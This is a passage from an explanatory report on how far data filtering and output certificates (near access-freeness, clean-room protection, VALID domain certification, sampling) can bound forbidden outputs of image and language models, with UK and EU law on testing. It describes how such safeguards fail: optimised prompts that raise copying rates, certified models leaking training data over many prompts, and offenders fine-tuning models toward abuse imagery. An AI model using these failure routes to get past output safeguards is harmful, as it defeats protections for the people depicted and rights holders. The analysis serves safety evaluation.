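Developers may have filtered nudity consistently and paid less attention to other categories. Friedrich and colleagues think the flat trend for nudity fits this explanation. But newer models also produce more realistic images, which alone could raise the measured rate. Fine-tuning on attractive, safe images may have raised it in this way in *No Safe Dose*.

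If better models produce more unsafe pictures of every kind, they should have produced more nudity too. Something probably held it back, and data filtering is an obvious candidate, though developers may also have suppressed nudity after training. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because most of the datasets are secret.

Developers also disagree about what counts as unsafe. A company that tries to exclude only illegal images, such as child abuse material and sexual deepfakes, could succeed completely and still score poorly under LlavaGuard, whose policy also covers weapons and disasters.

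Wu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion became safer with each version, which seems to contradict the rising trend. But they studied one developer's models over nine months, used mostly sexual prompts, and, in a manual check, found no improvement in other categories. Both studies suggest that developers' precautions have worked better for sexual content than for other unsafe images.

### Models trained on licensed pictures

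Getty Images filters its generator's training data mainly by licence and excludes news photographs. According to AIwire (2025), the generator also has strict safeguards against known likenesses and recognisable trademarks.

Some of Getty's claims are more plausible than others. A model can hardly draw a company's logo accurately if the logo wasn't in its training data, just as the image model trained without art couldn't imitate van Gogh. But Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, also told O'Brien (2023) that the generator "cannot produce the Pentagon getting bombed." A false news picture of an attack needs a large building, smoke and fire, all of which are common in stock photography. If the generator can't combine them, the lack of news photographs in its training data is probably not the reason. Even if the data contains no pictures of the Pentagon, an image of a similar building might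 mislead people.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Getty's generator with its request filter switched off. A test of the 2023 version might not apply to the current one. Getty Images (2025) says in a court complaint against Stability AI that it now offers the generator in partnership with the company Bria.

Getty also offers customers legal protection for the pictures they generate. Axios reported in 2023 that the company would cover customers' legal problems with these pictures, and the current Getty Images product page offers up to $50,000 per picture, with no cap for some customers. This gives Getty a financial reason to keep infringing pictures rare, but it doesn't require that they be impossible, since an insurer can make money as long as claims cost less than customers pay. Compensation also would not undo the harm if a model generated something like child abuse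 material.

Getty itself can add characters after training, because it offers companies custom fine-tuning on their own data. PYMNTS's *Inside Getty Images' GenAI Transformation Strategy* gives the example of a campaign called "Venomize My Pet", in which a model fine-tuned on Marvel's character data drew customers' pets to look like the villain Venom. Copyright was presumably not a problem, since the data was Marvel's own, but the example shows that a claim about the original training data doesn't carry over to the customised versions a company sells.

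Adobe also markets an image generator, Firefly, as safe for commercial use. One difficulty with licensed collections is that they can include AI-generated pictures, as Adobe's stock-picture collection does. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, forbids contributors of such pictures to use these names in prompts, titles or keywords. This keyword filter has the same weakness as a search of captions, because a contributor can describe a famous character without naming it and an image generator may still draw it.

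If a developer trains on a stock collection that includes AI-generated pictures, the new model learns indirectly from the data used to train those generators. Contributors may have the right to license each picture, but an audit of licences doesn't cover those earlier datasets. CommonCanvas had a simpler version of this problem when Mickey Mouse appeared in photographs with valid licences.

### What developers disclose

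Stability AI's disclosure for Stable Diffusion 2.0 was unusually useful because it named the dataset, the classifier and the threshold. While LAION-5B was available, anyone could apply the same filter to the same links and inspect what passed. Measuring the filter's detection rate, however, also requires a hand-labelled sample. According to Wu and colleagues, the company released Stable Diffusion XL less than a year later without comparable information about its data or safety measures.

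Friedrich and colleagues call for developers to be more open about the measures they use. For an excluded category, the most useful information would be how many instances the filter misses and what the model produces when other safeguards are off. A forbidden output could come from missed examples or from a new combination of permitted ones, which is hard to judge without knowing how many were missed. If results are reported only with the other safeguards on, a prompt filter could be the reason no forbidden output appears.

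### Agreement with the experiments

The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 resemble those of the controlled training runs. In *No Safe Dose*, removing all flagged pictures reduced nudity by 40%. From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, detections of female breasts on the I2P prompts fell by 48%, and detections of female genitalia fell by 39%. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because Stability AI also changed the encoder and later relaxed the filter. But in both cases, filtering reduced nudity considerably and still left much of it.

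The released models are much weaker evidence of whether a model can produce a category that is completely absent from its data. Suppose 1% of a billion pictures show nudity and a filter removes 99% of those. That would leave 100,000, far more than the 200 to 700 that a model needed to imitate a person or style. The missed pictures alone could therefore explain all the nudity that Stable Diffusion 2 produces, even if the model could not compose it from other things.

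A licensed-data model would allow a better test if the company could show that a particular logo or character never appears in its data. Testing for trademarks is also legal, unlike testing for child abuse material. Getty could switch off its request filter, have outsiders try 3,000 descriptions of famous logos, and publish the results. If none of the pictures showed a recognisable logo, prompts of that kind would probably produce one less than 0.1% of the time, which corresponds to a Q of about 3,000 or more.

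## What can be certified about a finished model

A developer can try to prove an upper bound on the probability of certain outputs, instead of inferring a model's outputs from its training data. Two ways of doing this compare the model with a second model that the developer trusts more. The developer can also generate many outputs and check them.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the probability that a model copies a protected work, even if the work is in its training data. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the deployed model responds to prompt x with output y, and let safe_C(y|x) be the same probability for a "safe" model trained without the work C. The deployed model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

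p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y|x).

Summing this inequality over all outputs that closely resemble C shows that the deployed model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce such an output. If k is 10 and the safe model has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of producing a given page by accident, the deployed model has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹⁷ of producing it. The definition follows US copyright law, under which a plaintiff must show both access to the original and substantial similarity, so a coincidental resemblance is not infringement.

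Vyas and colleagues need only two models, as long as each protected work appears in just one training example. Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation.

1. Split the data into two halves and train one model on each, q₁ and q₂. At least one of them has never seen C.
2. For each prompt and output, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
3. Divide by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

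The combined model's probability for any output is at most 1/Z(x) times the output's probability under either q₁ or q₂, so k is at most log₂(1/Z(x)). The more the two models agree, the closer Z(x) is to 1 and the smaller k is. Suppose each model has memorised a different poem, which it writes half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for each poem, so the combined model writes neither, and k is 1.

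Taking the minimum over all possible pictures isn't practical, so Vyas and colleagues also propose a version that draws a picture from a model trained on all the data and discards it if its probability under that model is more than 2^k times its probability under q₁ or q₂. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, after adding enough copies of two other pictures to make up about 2% of the data. With k = 500, the system discarded 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 pictures it kept was a copy of either added picture.

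The researchers estimate that a safe model would produce any one exact picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound is still below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. They note that this applies only to verbatim copies.

The construction is hard to adapt to a whole category. If a work appears in m training examples, the developer must split the data into m + 1 parts to be sure that one of them lacks it. For the 96,000 flagged pictures in *No Safe Dose*, that would mean 96,001 parts of about 83 pictures each. The developer could instead find all the flagged pictures and put them in one half, but that requires the complete audit that the certificate was meant to replace. The method also doesn't protect an open-weight model, since it controls only how the system chooses outputs. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters may still contain a full description of the training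 data.

### Near access-free models that copy

Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that the method can fail even for copyright. One proof uses a training method that stores each work under a short description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Suppose the work is in the first half of the data and a user types in the description. Then q₁ gives the work a probability of 1 and everything else zero. The other model wasn't trained on the work but still gives it a tiny probability, as language models do for every text. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore tiny for the work and zero for everything else. Dividing by the total raises the work's probability to 1, so the combined model always returns it. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because k depends on the prompt and is very large for this one.

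A fixed limit on k for all prompts doesn't protect the training data if users can try many prompts. Cohen describes a model that answers each prompt with a coin flip slightly biased toward one bit of the training data. If the safe model flips a fair coin and k is 0.1, the biased coin shows the correct bit about 53.6% of the time. With a few thousand flips per bit, a user can reconstruct the entire dataset.

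Nobody would train such models in practice, but Cohen also discusses an experiment on image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. Repeated attempts raised the chance of copying a target picture from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompts were optimised to copy it. Their software differed from the published algorithm, so the algorithm itself might not have failed as badly.

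### Clean-room protection

Cohen's alternative, clean-room protection, is named after an engineering practice in which a team that has never seen a competitor's product builds a compatible one from a specification, so that any similarity must be a coincidence. Cohen calls a user β-blameless if they would copy a protected work with probability at most β when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A training method offers clean-room protection if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. The definition covers any number of prompts and anything the user already knows.

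Differential privacy, a property of some training methods, can provide this protection. In its simplest form, adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The dataset must also be "golden", meaning that no protected work has left traces in more than one example. Cohen then proves that

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β,

where N is the number of protected works to which the dataset gives access. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the factor in front of β is about 30 million. A person who writes a wedding toast and accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen gives a less demanding 10⁻⁶, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹ but concedes that nobody can check this, not even the user. A golden dataset of tens of thousands of items seems feasible, which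 may be enough for fine-tuning, but Cohen considers one large enough for pretraining hopeless.

The guarantee is much weaker for an excluded category. If m examples of the category remain in the data, the factor e^ε becomes e^(εm), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for ε = 5 and only ten missed examples. The guarantee also covers only "blameless" users, meaning those who would rarely produce the category with a clean model. Cohen says that malicious users can always induce copying. Someone trying to make abuse images is not blameless in this sense, so the theorem does not limit their chance of success.

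Cohen also suggests a more modest use for dataset audits. When a model's output infringes copyright, the provider would pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can settle this by searching the data for one known work, which is much easier than finding every instance of a category.

### Domain certification

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* deals with systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that should answer only medical questions. Its method, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a small guide model G trained from scratch on text from the permitted domain.

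1. L writes an answer y to prompt x. The answer is N tokens long.
2. The system calculates how probable y is under L, given the prompt, and how probable it is under G, which never receives the prompt.
3. If L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T rejected answers, the system declines to respond.

Any particular answer has at most T chances to get through, and in each of them it must pass the test in step 3. The probability that a user receives it is therefore at most

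T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If a hostile prompt makes L almost certain to write a forbidden answer, the ratio between L and G becomes large and the system rejects the answer. A forbidden answer can get through only on prompts where L was unlikely to write it.

For an answer of 20 tokens with k = 5 and T = 1, the factor 2^(kN) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The bound falls to 10⁻¹⁰ only if the guide gives the tokens a typical probability of about 1% or less. A small guide may well assign probabilities that low when the subject is missing from its training data. Each extra token lowers the bound when the guide's typical probability is below 2^(−k) and raises it when that probability is above 2^(−k).

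### Legitimate answers that the system refuses

The researchers tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. In the medical test, L had 8 billion parameters and G had 184 million. They trained G on about 200,000 medical question-answer pairs, then on L's answers to medical questions. They used questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography, as forbidden text.

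A stricter certificate requires a lower k, which makes the system reject more legitimate answers. The table shows scores on a medical benchmark. A question counts toward the score only if L answers it correctly and the system accepts the correct full-length answer.

| Certified limit for each forbidden text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

At a limit of 10⁻⁵ and with one attempt per question, the system refused 15% of legitimate medical answers. Allowing more attempts reduces refusals, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, T.

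The bounds in the table are for the worst text in the forbidden collection, and most texts have much stronger ones. With k set so that the system refused 10% of legitimate answers, 95% of the forbidden texts in each of the three domains had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. A few short or ordinary-sounding texts can therefore determine how many legitimate answers the system has to refuse.

The certificate also limits the probability of each forbidden text separately, and only for texts in a finite test collection. If a category contains a million texts and each has a limit of 10⁻⁹, their total probability could still be as high as one in a thousand. Real categories can be much larger, since there are far more than a million ways to explain tax fraud. The researchers acknowledge that adding up the limits for a whole category isn't feasible, because nobody can list all its members.

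G never receives the prompt, so it can't detect whether an answer fits the question. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about filing tax returns, but a tax chatbot might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. G may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID is therefore better suited to keeping a medical chatbot off the topic of tax fraud than to preventing it from recommending a lethal dose.

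### When the safe model produces the category

Both certificates depend on how often the safe model or the guide produces the excluded category. This is expected to be rare because their training data lack the category, which is the same inference a dataset audit relies on.

In *No Safe Dose*, the model trained with the strictest filter still produced flagged pictures on 13.6% of the mostly adversarial test prompts. If a developer used it as the safe model, the bound on the deployed model's rate of flagged pictures would be 13.6% at k = 0, where the two models behave identically. The bound would be 27.2% at k = 1, 54.4% at k = 2, and 108.8% at k = 3, which is no limit at all. Even if half of the flagged pictures were false alarms, the bound would reach 100% at a k of about 3.9.

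A rarer category leaves more room, but not a great deal. Each row gives the k at which the bound reaches 100%.

| Rate at which the safe model produces the category | Largest useful k |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 19.9 |
| One in a trillion | 39.9 |

The values of k in the experiments were often higher than this. Vyas and colleagues used 500 for pictures. For their larger language model, with 350 million parameters, k averaged about 0.23 per token, which adds up to 23 over a passage of 100 tokens. This is a strong guarantee against copying one particular passage, because a safe model would almost never write those 100 tokens by chance, but it doesn't rule out a category that the safe model produces once in a million attempts.

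In the VALID example with 20 tokens and k = 5, the certificate limits the category only if the guide's total probability for all forbidden answers of that length is below 10⁻³⁰, which is too low to confirm by sampling.

Both methods work best for long, specific outputs that a model is very unlikely to produce unless it has memorised them. Neither was designed for broad categories. For example, a film studio could use near access-freeness to limit verbatim copies of a script, but pictures of one of its characters would be harder to cover because many different pictures could show the character.

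### Certification by sampling

A developer can estimate the rate of an excluded category directly by drawing prompts at random, generating an output for each and checking the results. Let ε now be the highest rate the developer would accept, and δ the acceptable probability of being wrong. The calculation is the same as for a random sample of training files, so the number n of clean outputs needed is given by

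n ≈ (1/ε) × ln(1/δ).

With δ = 5%, this is the rule of three. A limit of one in a million takes about three million clean outputs. Reducing δ to one in a million raises that to about 13.8 million, so greater confidence requires relatively few extra outputs, while a limit ten times as strict always requires ten times as many. At ten seconds per picture, one machine would need nearly a year to generate three million pictures.

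These figures assume that every output is clean and that the checker never misses a forbidden one. If one output belongs to the category, the 95% bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the checker finds only half of the forbidden outputs, the bound doubles.

For most categories, sampling the deployed model is more informative than comparing it with a safe model. If k is 3, three million clean outputs from a safe model imply a limit of about eight in a million on the deployed model's rate of excluded outputs. The same number of clean outputs from the deployed model itself gives a limit of one in a million, without training a second model. Near access-freeness is more useful for events such as verbatim copying, which may be too rare to measure by sampling.

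The result of a sampling test applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If one prompt in ten million always produces the category, a test of three million random prompts has a 74% chance of missing every such prompt. Even if the developer's certificate of one in a million is correct, a user who finds one of those prompts will get the category on the first attempt. VALID's bound doesn't have this weakness because it holds for every prompt.

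The certificate also no longer holds if anyone changes the model or the way it generates outputs. Fine-tuning made an image model draw a Pokémon it had never produced before. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet reports that offenders already adapt off-the-shelf models by training them on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. Even if tests of the original model find no excluded outputs, these adapted versions can still produce them.

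### Permission to test in the United Kingdom

Sampling a model to test for abuse images can be a crime. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), criminal liability under British law kept developers from running such tests. The government proposed a defence for authorised testers. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, extends the defence to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

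According to the factsheet, the defence Parliament approved is a power for the minister to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators made for child abuse material, for example to find out what the models can do. Parliament's approval didn't immediately authorise anyone to test. The UK Government plans to set out the details in regulations, including safety conditions for testers. In its policy paper, the government argues for keeping the option of a new offence, punishable by a fine, for authorised testers who seriously break those conditions.

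The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the minister choose when most of the others start. It is unclear whether the minister has authorised any testers yet.

The testing provision permits testing but doesn't set a standard that a model must meet. CARE describes its purpose as ensuring that AI systems "cannot create" abuse images, but a test can only show that a model didn't create them on the prompts that the testers tried. Testing can still be very valuable. If even one prompt produced such an image, that would prove that an audit had failed to prevent the category. Testing would also mean that researchers no longer had to rely entirely on substitutes such as children wearing glasses.

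The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator intended for child abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. The official text still marks this offence as not in force. According to the UK Government, it targets people who optimise models for this purpose and doesn't criminalise ordinary AI developers. A developer therefore doesn't commit the offence merely because someone later misuses a general-purpose model.

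### What the European ban requires

The European Union has gone further by banning some systems. Three new provisions in Article 5 of the AI Act apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. They cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent.

The ban applies to systems designed to produce such content and to some general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the ban covers systems where these outputs are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* similarly refers to "reasonable and adequate safety measures". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a summary of the provisional agreement, adds that the ban also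 applies to anyone who uses a system to create the content.

European law requires providers to take reasonable measures, but they don't have to prove that the probability of a forbidden output is zero. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that negotiators included the exception for effective safety measures to spare general-purpose models.

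The words "reproducible" and "effective" concern what a system does, so a clean dataset may not be enough. An image model that produces the category within a dozen attempts would probably count as producing it reproducibly, however careful the audit was. A developer that found no forbidden output in three million attempts with realistic and hostile prompts would have a much better case, but making those attempts may itself be illegal. Orrick notes that the ban on abuse material is subject to a "without right" defence under each member state's law, so a provider's right to test for it could depend on the country.
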